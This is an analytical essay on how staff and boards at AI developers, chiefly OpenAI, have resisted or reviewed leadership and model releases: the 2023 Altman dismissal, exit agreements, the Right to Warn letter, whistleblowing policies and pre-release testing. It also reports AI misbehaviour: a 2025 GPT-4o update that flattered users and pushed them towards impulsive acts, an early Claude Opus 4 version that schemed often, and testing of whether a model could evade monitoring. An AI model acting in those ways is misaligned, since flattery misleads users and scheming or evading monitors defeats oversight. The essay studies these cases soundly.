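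Concern about safety played some part in the board's decision to remove Altman. Republic World reports that Sutskever called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI". According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that directors increasingly doubted whether they were exercising meaningful oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". On this view, directors who could not believe the chief executive about a routine review would have no way to check him when a model was dangerous, so they had to act before then. This partly supports the idea that resistance grows with the stakes, because the prospect of higher stakes helped motivate the objectors. But it isn't evidence of how a board behaves once a dangerous model exists.

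The timing of Sutskever's move against Altman is also more consistent with a new opportunity than with growing danger. OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 during the year or so that he waited, and by his account he acted once the board's membership had changed. This matches the finding from other workplaces that people report problems more readily when they feel they have leverage. Sutskever thought Altman should go well before he had any leverage, but an outsider watching OpenAI that year would have seen no resistance from him.

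### Why the intervention failed

The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, but almost all of OpenAI's value lay in its staff and the models they were building, and the board could not make anyone work for his successor. Once nearly all the employees had threatened to leave, the board had to choose between bringing Altman back and losing almost all of the staff.

Resigning in protest is rare because it is normally expensive. Microsoft greatly reduced that expense by offering every OpenAI employee a job, and its chief technology officer said publicly that it would match their pay. The risk to each employee also fell as more of them signed the letter threatening to resign. This collective refusal overturned a decision by the board, which was responsible for overseeing the company, whereas optimists often count on such refusals to stop a reckless company.

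Employees had money at risk as well. Before the dismissal, a group of investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy shares from OpenAI's staff at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The crisis put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after Altman returned. Even an employee who privately agreed with the board had a financial reason to sign. If nine in ten colleagues were going to leave, the shares would lose most of their value whatever that employee thought of Altman. (The same pressure would be much greater now. Ortutay and O'Brien put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion in May 2026, about ten times as much.)

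The board told staff almost nothing about why it had fired Altman. It gave them one sentence about candour, and the evidence was in a memo that its author had designed to disappear. In their letter, employees complained that the directors had never supported their allegations with written evidence, despite many requests. McCauley said that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. These reports are second-hand, but if they are accurate, many employees heard a much more vivid account from Altman than from the board.

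The directors kept their discussions secret because Altman might have persuaded one of them to change sides. They had only four of the six votes, so losing one would have defeated the plan. But secrecy also kept them from checking their evidence with the people it concerned, securing the support of senior staff or warning Microsoft. The vote succeeded, but because they had prepared in secret, the directors had very few allies the next morning.

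They then lost the allies they had. Murati, who had supplied the evidence, and Sutskever, who had written the memo, both signed the letter. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. He also said that he had not been worried about losing his equity, though his lawyer would not let him say how much it was worth. He had not expected his colleagues to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

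### Did staff choose money over safety?

The letter can be read cynically, as OpenAI's employees choosing their shares over safety, or as an objection to a badly run dismissal. A group of directors, most of whom staff seldom saw, had removed a popular leader without warning, would not say why, and appeared willing to let the company collapse. An employee who cared a great deal about safety could easily have signed, and might have thought that a safety-minded board had just shown itself unfit for the job, or that the same research would continue at Microsoft with no nonprofit board above it.

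Good evidence supports this reading. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience. WilmerHale found that the directors acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. If Sutskever's testimony is accurate, at least one signatory with a large stake in OpenAI had other reasons for signing.

The signatures don't show why employees signed. They could have signed because they were worried about the share sale or appalled by the process, and many were probably both. The board never asked them to choose between money and safety, since it did not say that safety was at issue. Learning how they would have chosen would require a case in which the directors published a failed safety test, stopped a release because of it and then faced a revolt.

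The letter therefore suggests that a board's decision can fail if staff do not understand it, and that a pending share sale makes staff less patient with a poor explanation. It is poor evidence that OpenAI's staff would knowingly trade safety for money. Both problems could also arise if a pause trigger were met. Some of the evidence for a pause might be too sensitive to share widely, for instance if it showed how to attack critical computer systems. The directors would then again be asking employees to accept a large loss on trust.

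Toner, McCauley and Sutskever also lost their board seats after opposing Altman. Sutskever resigned from the company in May 2024 and testified that he left because he had a vision better suited to a new company. He lost his influence at OpenAI after the dismissal but apparently did not suffer financially, since the value of his stake in the company has gone up. Other safety staff left in the same period.

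### The Safety and Security Committee

The 2023 board had no standing committee for safety decisions. Its successor created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee could at first only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its four directors. He stepped down from it later that year. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI named Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair and gave the committee the power, shared with the full board, to delay a release. By then the committee had reviewed the criteria and test results for o1, a model OpenAI was releasing at the time.

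The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the change and extracted promises in exchange for letting it through. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists several that bear on safety:

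- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.
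- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

The power to remove directors was weaker than it seems. The two boards had the same members at the time apart from Kolter, so the nonprofit's directors would mostly have been removing themselves. The committee's power to halt a release is more useful, because the committee does not have to wait for OpenAI to judge that a model has crossed a threshold. However, this is the strongest measure the attorney general names. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but it is not clear that it could order the company to stop a training run, as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework would require.

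Not for Private Gain, a campaign against the original plan, called the outcome a substantial improvement but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, 2025). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode and a persistent critic of OpenAI, was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire its own staff. That would make it less dependent on the company's leadership for information.

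Delaying a model is a far milder step than dismissing a chief executive. A month's delay doesn't threaten anyone's job and is unlikely to wreck a share sale, so employees have much less reason to revolt. With the power to delay models, the 2023 directors might have held back one that had not gone through its review. That power would have helped less with their main complaint, that they could not believe what Altman told them.

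There is no public record of the committee using its power. When O'Brien asked Kolter in 2025 whether it had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. In 2026 OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it later withheld a successor model. OpenAI presented the Astra delays as its own decisions and did not mention the committee. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement from the head of safety systems explaining why the successor was held back, which does not mention the committee either. The committee may have insisted on these decisions in private, or executives may have held the models back because they expected it to object. It may also have had little to do with either decision.

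In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that also works on alignment. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) notes that he has also been a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models. He is a non-voting observer on the company's own board. OpenAI may have appointed him partly to meet an obligation. It had promised Delaware that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors would not sit on the company's board, and Kolter seems to have been the only such director until then.

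Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports that Christiano has said the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her from the board or asking her to leave. Three years later the nonprofit appointed Christiano, who had already criticised the company in public, and its announcement praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

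## OpenAI's 2024 resignations, exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Six months after the board failed to remove Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's main team for long-term safety research, resigned in the same week. Sutskever had written the memo against Altman. Leike said publicly that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities. Their departures drew attention to a dispute over what people leaving OpenAI were allowed to say about the company.

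### The Superalignment team and its computing power

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined, which the company thought might try to kill or enslave people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Leike and Sutskever led the team together, though Sutskever never returned to work after the board crisis.

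Leike announced his resignation on 15 May 2024 without giving a reason. Two days later he wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He added that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

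Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to the promised share. Its quarterly computing budgets were far below 20%, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Tech Brew cites a later *New Yorker* report that the team received only about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

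It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, 1% or 2% in the first year would have been on schedule, though this interpretation is generous because OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months. The researchers could complain that they were short of chips, but they couldn't say when the company had broken its promise. Staff would have the same trouble with a pause trigger that had an equally vague threshold.

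Five sources said the shortages of computing power grew worse after the board crisis, while another said the team had been short from the start. Several said that without Sutskever, nobody on the team had enough influence to get more. If so, the attempt to remove Altman weakened the safety staff who stayed. The sources were all anonymous, and some may have resented losing, but OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

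Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI needed to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model", which is very nearly what the optimists expect of AI developers. But they planned to do this mainly by testing models then in development, and put less weight on theoretical work about controlling much more powerful ones. So the dispute was partly about when the danger would arrive. Leike's team was preparing for systems that did not exist yet, and it needed chips that OpenAI could use for products straight away. According to Jones's theory of moral intensity, colleagues would find it easier to put off dealing with a danger that seemed further away.

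### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI's employees receive much of their pay as equity, which vests once they have earned it. When employees left, the company asked them to sign an agreement never to criticise it. The agreement was secret. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox journalist Kelsey Piper's report that even acknowledging the agreement existed was a breach.

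Kahn reports that people who broke the agreement could lose their vested equity, and that OpenAI told staff they would also lose it if they refused to sign. According to Business Insider, a California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, mostly forecasting, and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost trust in the company's leaders. He refused to sign the exit agreement, even though he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a history by a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, cites estimates that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million. Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted "to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future" but was not yet sure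 what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he was not entirely free to speak.

In an online comment on 11 May, Kokotajlo revealed what he had given up, and Vox published Piper's investigation on 17 May. OpenAI contacted him within three hours. The next day Altman promised that the company would not take anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed. OpenAI then told former employees that it had never cancelled any vested equity and never would. It removed the clause against criticising the company from its standard exit papers and released people who had already agreed to it, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them.

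Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept his equity, but he had expected to lose most of what his family owned. Personal stakes, like safety stakes, have to be judged by what an objector expected at the time, so the outcome doesn't show that he risked little.

Altman apologised for the clause and said he had not known about it. Days later, Vox published leaked documents that cast doubt on this. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents containing the equity threat. Business Insider dates one of these documents, incorporation papers for the company that handles OpenAI's equity, to April 2023. Altman's signature makes his explanation harder to accept, although he may have signed without noticing the threat.

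AIWI's history cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed such agreements, which OpenAI seems to have used since 2017. Silence from people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore very weak evidence that they had no safety concerns, although some signers probably had nothing critical to say. Any count of early objections is likely to be too low.

### The Right to Warn letter

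On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, four of them current employees and seven former. The other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as did two of the seven former ones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name.

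Seven months before the June letter, more than 700 OpenAI employees had signed the demand for Altman's return. The difference in numbers suggests that the personal stakes were different too, since the four current OpenAI employees who signed the June letter lacked the protection of a large group. It doesn't measure what staff believed, because the organisers of the June letter may never have sought a mass petition.

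The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not use agreements to forbid criticism over risk, or take away vested benefits because of such criticism.
2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let them raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
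4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last is the most contentious, because an employee might decide too easily that the other routes had failed. The signatories tried to limit it by accepting that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed.

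The signatories mainly argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A researcher who warns that a model could escape human control might therefore lack the protection given to someone who reports fraud. The signatories added that companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that special corporate structures were not enough to change this. OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had lost a conflict with the company's staff the previous November, was an obvious example.

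The letter gave a general warning about risks up to human extinction, but it described no dangerous model or bad release. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) raised this omission in its headline. The signatories may have known of nothing specific, or their confidentiality agreements may have prevented them from describing it. Outsiders could not tell which, and the signatories were complaining about this lack of information.

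An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. She pointed to the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline OpenAI had opened in April, and to the new Safety and Security Committee. AIWI's history reports that Google did not answer requests for comment.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

By July, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which has rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to it. According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024), they said that OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements could have led to penalties for staff who took concerns to federal regulators. PYMNTS's *OpenAI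 Whistleblowers* reports that they also said the company had made employees waive their right to the payments that US law offers whistleblowers.

OpenAI had withdrawn its exit terms by then, so the complaint was partly about past agreements. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) quotes a request that the SEC investigate those agreements and check whether the company's changes complied with SEC rules. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports OpenAI's reply that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. Both sides could be partly right, because an employee who stood to lose millions of dollars might be too afraid to speak even if the agreement contained no such ban.

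The complaint also avoided the problem that the Right to Warn signatories had described. No law prohibited OpenAI from building a risky model, but federal rules prohibited it from stopping people from talking to the SEC. The whistleblowers could therefore report a possible breach of the law without having to prove that the technology was dangerous.

In August, Republican senator Grassley (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI had changed its agreements and how often employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities. AIWI found no public record of SEC action on the complaint.

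### Company channels for raising concerns

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal policy on raising concerns. Staff could take concerns to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line. The policy banned retaliation and confirmed that employees could go to regulators.

But the protection was weakest for objections to the company's research and release decisions, which matter most here. OpenAI (2024) promised to investigate reports of misconduct, meaning breaches of the law or of its own rules. It instead referred objections to its "research and product roadmap or launches" to the teams responsible for those subjects. If a researcher thought that a lawful release was too dangerous, the objection could therefore go to the people planning the release.

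The company narrowed this gap in January 2026 by creating a category for AI safety concerns, which covers any good-faith worry that a model could cause harm, whether or not anyone has broken a rule (OpenAI, 2026). The compliance team reviews the concern with experts and may pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. It may also conclude that suitable people have already considered the matter, and take no further action. The review is meant to check whether the right people are deciding with enough information, and OpenAI specifies that it is not a formal investigation. An employee who thinks that well-informed executives are making a terrible mistake may therefore achieve little by using it.

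Many of the critics' doubts concern who receives the reports. Transformer objected that OpenAI's 2024 channels ran through its legal team, which would also defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the nonprofit AIWI, quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, that company lawyers must serve the company and need not pass complaints to the government. AIWI thinks the compliance team's larger role partly answers this objection, but it could not establish how independent that team is of the lawyers and executives. It also could not find any right to appeal to the Safety and Security Committee.

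Reporting internally does seem to carry a real risk of retaliation. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) says that, at the SEC, people had reported internally first in 75% of successful cases and in 95% of cases involving retaliation. At face value, those figures make retaliation about six times as likely for people who started inside the company. The true ratio could be very different, since the two figures cover different sets of cases. Part of the gap must also exist because employers can't punish reports they don't know about.

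Anthropic also had non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. It began removing them in June 2024 and said it would not enforce the old ones. In December 2025 it published a whistleblowing policy, which AIWI praised as the first that a frontier developer had released without pressure from a scandal or regulator. The policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Reports go to the executive in charge of the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive.

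This limit could matter a good deal because staff can use the channel to report that Anthropic has broken a promise, but it is unclear whether they could use it to object when the company rewrites one. Anthropic also has an emergency system for incidents of harmful use and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. The forum looks like the better place for such an objection, though nobody is obliged to act on a suggestion.

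### Rules on speaking, and decisions about models

OpenAI had met most of the first Right to Warn demand before the letter was published. It has partly met the second and third demands with an anonymous reporting line and a clear right to approach regulators, but it has no independent expert body to receive reports. It has not accepted the fourth. OpenAI (2026) still forbids current and former employees from revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, and lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

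No public evidence shows that the objectors changed a decision to train or release a model in 2024. Leike's team asked for computing power and mostly didn't get it. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Its hurried testing prompted several employees to speak out, according to press reports that Grassley cited, but the model was already public by then. The Right to Warn signatories did not ask any company to delay anything, so their letter was not a failed attempt to stop a release.

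The Safety and Security Committee is the best candidate for an indirect effect of the resignations. OpenAI created it less than two weeks after Leike explained his resignation, and later gave it the power to delay releases. The timing suggests a connection, but the new board had its own reasons to want such a committee after the events of November 2023.

OpenAI may have given way on the exit agreements but not on computing power because the exit agreements mattered less to its business. Letting former employees criticise the company caused it some embarrassment, whereas a fifth of its 2023 computing power was worth a great deal of money and could have gone into products. If that difference was decisive, objectors should expect less success the more a concession requires a company to give up, and a pause in training would require it to give up a great deal. But the exit terms were also written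 down, legally doubtful and widely reported, while the refusals of extra chips were private and the promise behind them was vague. A pause trigger with a clear, published threshold would be written down and public like the exit terms, even though honouring it would be a far greater sacrifice.

The new freedom to speak may also have affected later decisions, though the effect is hard to trace, because executives now have to assume that people who resign over a release can say why. William Saunders, who had left the Superalignment team in February 2024, told the US Senate that September that companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe. Departures continued, and Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). Saunders and another signatory, Daniel Ziegler, now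 work at Anthropic, where they can argue as employees about that frontier developer's next release but not about OpenAI's.

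## How much review routine and high-risk releases receive

By most measures, developers review their riskiest models more heavily than others. The evidence is weakest for time spent on testing, and part of the pattern may come from how developers decide which models are risky. Heavier review could make internal resistance easier, because the review before a release is usually a safety researcher's best chance to argue against it. If riskier models get longer reviews by more senior staff, worried employees have more chances to object and better evidence to use.

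### Measuring a review from outside

The time testers get is the most direct measure of review. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models, after allowing months in the past. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said they discovered some dangerous abilities only after two months. Another, who was testing o3 before its release, complained that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important, which is the opposite of what the optimists expect.

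OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That is a fair point, because a test suite can cover in an afternoon what once took a team weeks, so the number of days can fall without the review getting weaker. (A suite can't find a problem that nobody has written a test for, though.)

Outside evaluators' access matters more than their number, though the number is easier to count. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes very different arrangements for two evaluators of the same model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with OpenAI's production filters switched off and also received a version that OpenAI had built not to refuse requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, studied whether Astra could evade monitoring. Although Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, AISI had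 limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. In its evaluations, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

An evaluator may also test a different configuration from the one the public gets. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but that AISI could not run the tests needed to check the final configuration. A list of evaluators for that release would include a government body, even though the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked at launch.

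The seniority of the person who approves a release is limited evidence of how much scrutiny it received. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision for both harmless and dangerous models. Senior people can also have the most at stake commercially, so they may not be more sceptical than the people below them.

System cards are public and their pages are easy to count, but page counts are an unreliable measure of scrutiny. Cards have tended to get longer regardless of risk, as developers add tests for new features and new kinds of harm. The Astra card covers eating disorders and image inputs as well as cyberattacks. Within four weeks, OpenAI had also added appendices on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on an agent product called dots, so counting the card's pages would overstate how much scrutiny Astra itself received.

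The date of a card is a better measure, because outsiders can't check the evidence at launch if the card is late. OpenAI published the card for GPT-4o 87 days after the model's launch in May 2024. Google took 22 days to publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and the first version did not mention the company's own safety framework. xAI took six weeks to publish a card for Grok 4, its flagship model, which it released in July 2025. OpenAI never wrote a card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

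Developers considered most of these models to be below any dangerous threshold, which is consistent with the view that lapses happen where little is at stake. Grok 4 fits that view poorly, because xAI was presenting it as one of the most capable models in the world. A card published on time can also be unfinished. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI expanded the card's account of the limits of its alignment tests, and 19 days after the release it corrected medical results that came from a misconfigured test.

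The last measure is the set of safeguards a developer must put in place before going ahead. Safeguards cost money, so they are harder to fake than page counts. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. But safeguards follow automatically from the risk level a developer assigns, so they show that the developer acted on its finding, but not how thoroughly it investigated first.

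### How a release moves up the chain

OpenAI has set out the most detailed procedure. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI takes a model through these steps:

1. Staff decide whether the framework applies. It covers every frontier model meant for the public, but an incremental update only if the model's abilities have jumped unexpectedly. The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases.
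2. Automated tests produce scores, which staff compare with marks set in advance. A score above the mark indicates that the model may have reached the High or Critical level. The results go to the group in a Capabilities Report.
3. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it is unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation.
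4. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, and the group judges whether the remaining risk is small enough.
5. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Most of the additional work comes in steps 3 and 4, and much of it is discretionary. OpenAI will bring in outside evaluators if it thinks a release warrants them and they are available. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair. It can also decide without the group, and OpenAI says so explicitly so that nobody can stall a launch by prolonging the review.

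When OpenAI introduced the framework in December 2023, it promised to send all the group's reports to leadership and the board at the same time, as ETV Bharat reported. The 2025 version instead gives the board committee "visibility into processes" and lets it ask for more. Directors are unlikely to ask for a report unless they suspect it is worth reading, and they have the least reason to suspect that when everyone calls the release routine. The company's leaders brief the committee on major releases, but this depends on someone classifying a release as major.

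*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, argues that in the later steps OpenAI says too little about how much assurance it needs that the safeguards work, so the framework does not commit it to much. Two reviews could then follow the same steps even if testers spent a week trying to break the safeguards in one and three months in the other. OpenAI's rewrite of the framework may change these steps in any case.

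Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from late 2024 until February 2026, a new model got a full assessment if it was notably more capable than the last fully assessed model, or if six months of improvements had accumulated. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer used the results to decide whether the model was safely below the next threshold. They would probably seek internal and outside comment before a high-stakes decision, and after other decisions. If they went ahead, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, before the release. Anthropic therefore planned for more review at higher stakes, although the same two people judged how high the stakes were. Its 2026 policy adds periodic Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from the company's models rather than clear a single launch.

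Google DeepMind sets early-warning thresholds somewhat below its "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without safeguards. A model that reaches an early-warning threshold triggers a response plan, which internal councils review. If a model reaches a critical level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and a governance body must approve it before general release. This requirement may not cover earlier public access, such as when Google first offered Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model.

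A model judged to be below the thresholds leaves this process early. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend "no further action" if the model's automated scores stay below the thresholds. The model then needs no Safeguards Report, and smaller or fine-tuned versions of it ordinarily need no extra safety measures. OpenAI also did not repeat its safety tests for the "pro" setting of GPT-5, which uses more computing power on each answer, because it considered the results for the standard setting a strong proxy. For updates to existing models, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework allows "light touch evaluations", which check whether a model needs more safeguards or a new report.

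Such a model still goes through ordinary safety tests, including tests of how it answers people who mention suicide. But under all of these policies, review increases at the thresholds rather than smoothly with risk, so a model just below a threshold may get little more attention than one far below it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The lighter process missed sycophancy in one minor release. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

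The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes reward agreement, so training on their ratings can make a model more sycophantic. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, the update went through automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on checks by experienced staff and a trial with a small number of users. The automated results generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and were doing related research.

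Some of the staff who tried the model by hand thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the model because the trial users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over the staff who had tried the model.

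OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and monitored early use over the weekend. By Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

The testers' internal resistance was very mild. They could only advise, and OpenAI does not report that any of them asked for a delay. OpenAI also mentions no deadline or rival's launch, but it gave more weight to evidence that customers were pleased than to the testers' impressions. That is a less obvious kind of commercial pressure, and probably a more common one.

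OpenAI also thought little was at stake. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, and it admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. Ten days before the launch, it had removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. It promised to keep studying emotional effects outside the framework. A model that gives slightly worse advice to a very large number of people could therefore be released without the Safety Advisory Group considering it. OpenAI mentions neither the group nor the board committee in its account.

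Afterwards OpenAI concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to test for sycophancy, to consider a trial phase for volunteers, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. The last promise would make a tester's unease count in the decision to launch.

There is still a good argument for reviewing some launches lightly, because mistakes that are easy to reverse call for less caution. OpenAI could undo this launch in about a day because it had kept the old model. The argument fails if a copy of a dangerous model leaks, or if an agent attacks someone during a test, because restoring the previous version would not undo the harm.

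### Eight releases compared

The table is ordered roughly from low to high assessed risk and relies on what the developers have published. "ASL-3" is Anthropic's third AI Safety Level, a set of safeguards for models that might substantially help someone with basic training make weapons of mass destruction. Blank cells mean the information is unknown.

| Release | Date | Developer's risk finding | Safety report | Outside testers named | Safeguards triggered by the finding |
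|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | Not a frontier model | No system card | | None |
| GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | | No system card | | |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Medium, on a scale since revised | 87 days later | METR, Apollo Research, over 100 individuals | None |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Below High | Same day | METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Below all critical levels, but past the cyber alert threshold | 22 days later | | More frequent testing, faster work on cyber safeguards |
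| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | High for biology, as a precaution | Same day | SecureBio, UK AISI | Monitoring and blocking of biological misuse |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | ASL-3, as a precaution | Same day | UK and US government institutes, Apollo Research | Tighter security and filters against weapons questions |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Critical for cyber, High for biology | Same day | UK AISI, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan | Encrypted models, monitoring of all tool use, alignment tests before internal use |

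Almost no figures are available for how many days each model was tested. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful but that it had not cut corners. METR said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time before its release. The list of testers may also be incomplete, since Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* also credits Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, with testing Astra.

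All three models above a threshold had a same-day report, new safeguards and named outside testers. Of the other five, only o3 had a same-day report. This is what one would expect if models assessed as riskier get more intensive review.

Eight hand-picked releases from three companies cannot establish a trend, and the risk scales are not comparable, so the order of Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent could easily be reversed. The table also doesn't show how good the testing was or whether anyone objected. Apollo, for example, tested an early version of Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed so often. Anthropic published that advice in its system card and released a later version.

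A more serious problem is that every model above a threshold came out later than every model below one, so the difference may only reflect the industry getting better at publishing reports on time. Comparing releases from about the same date helps to separate the two explanations.

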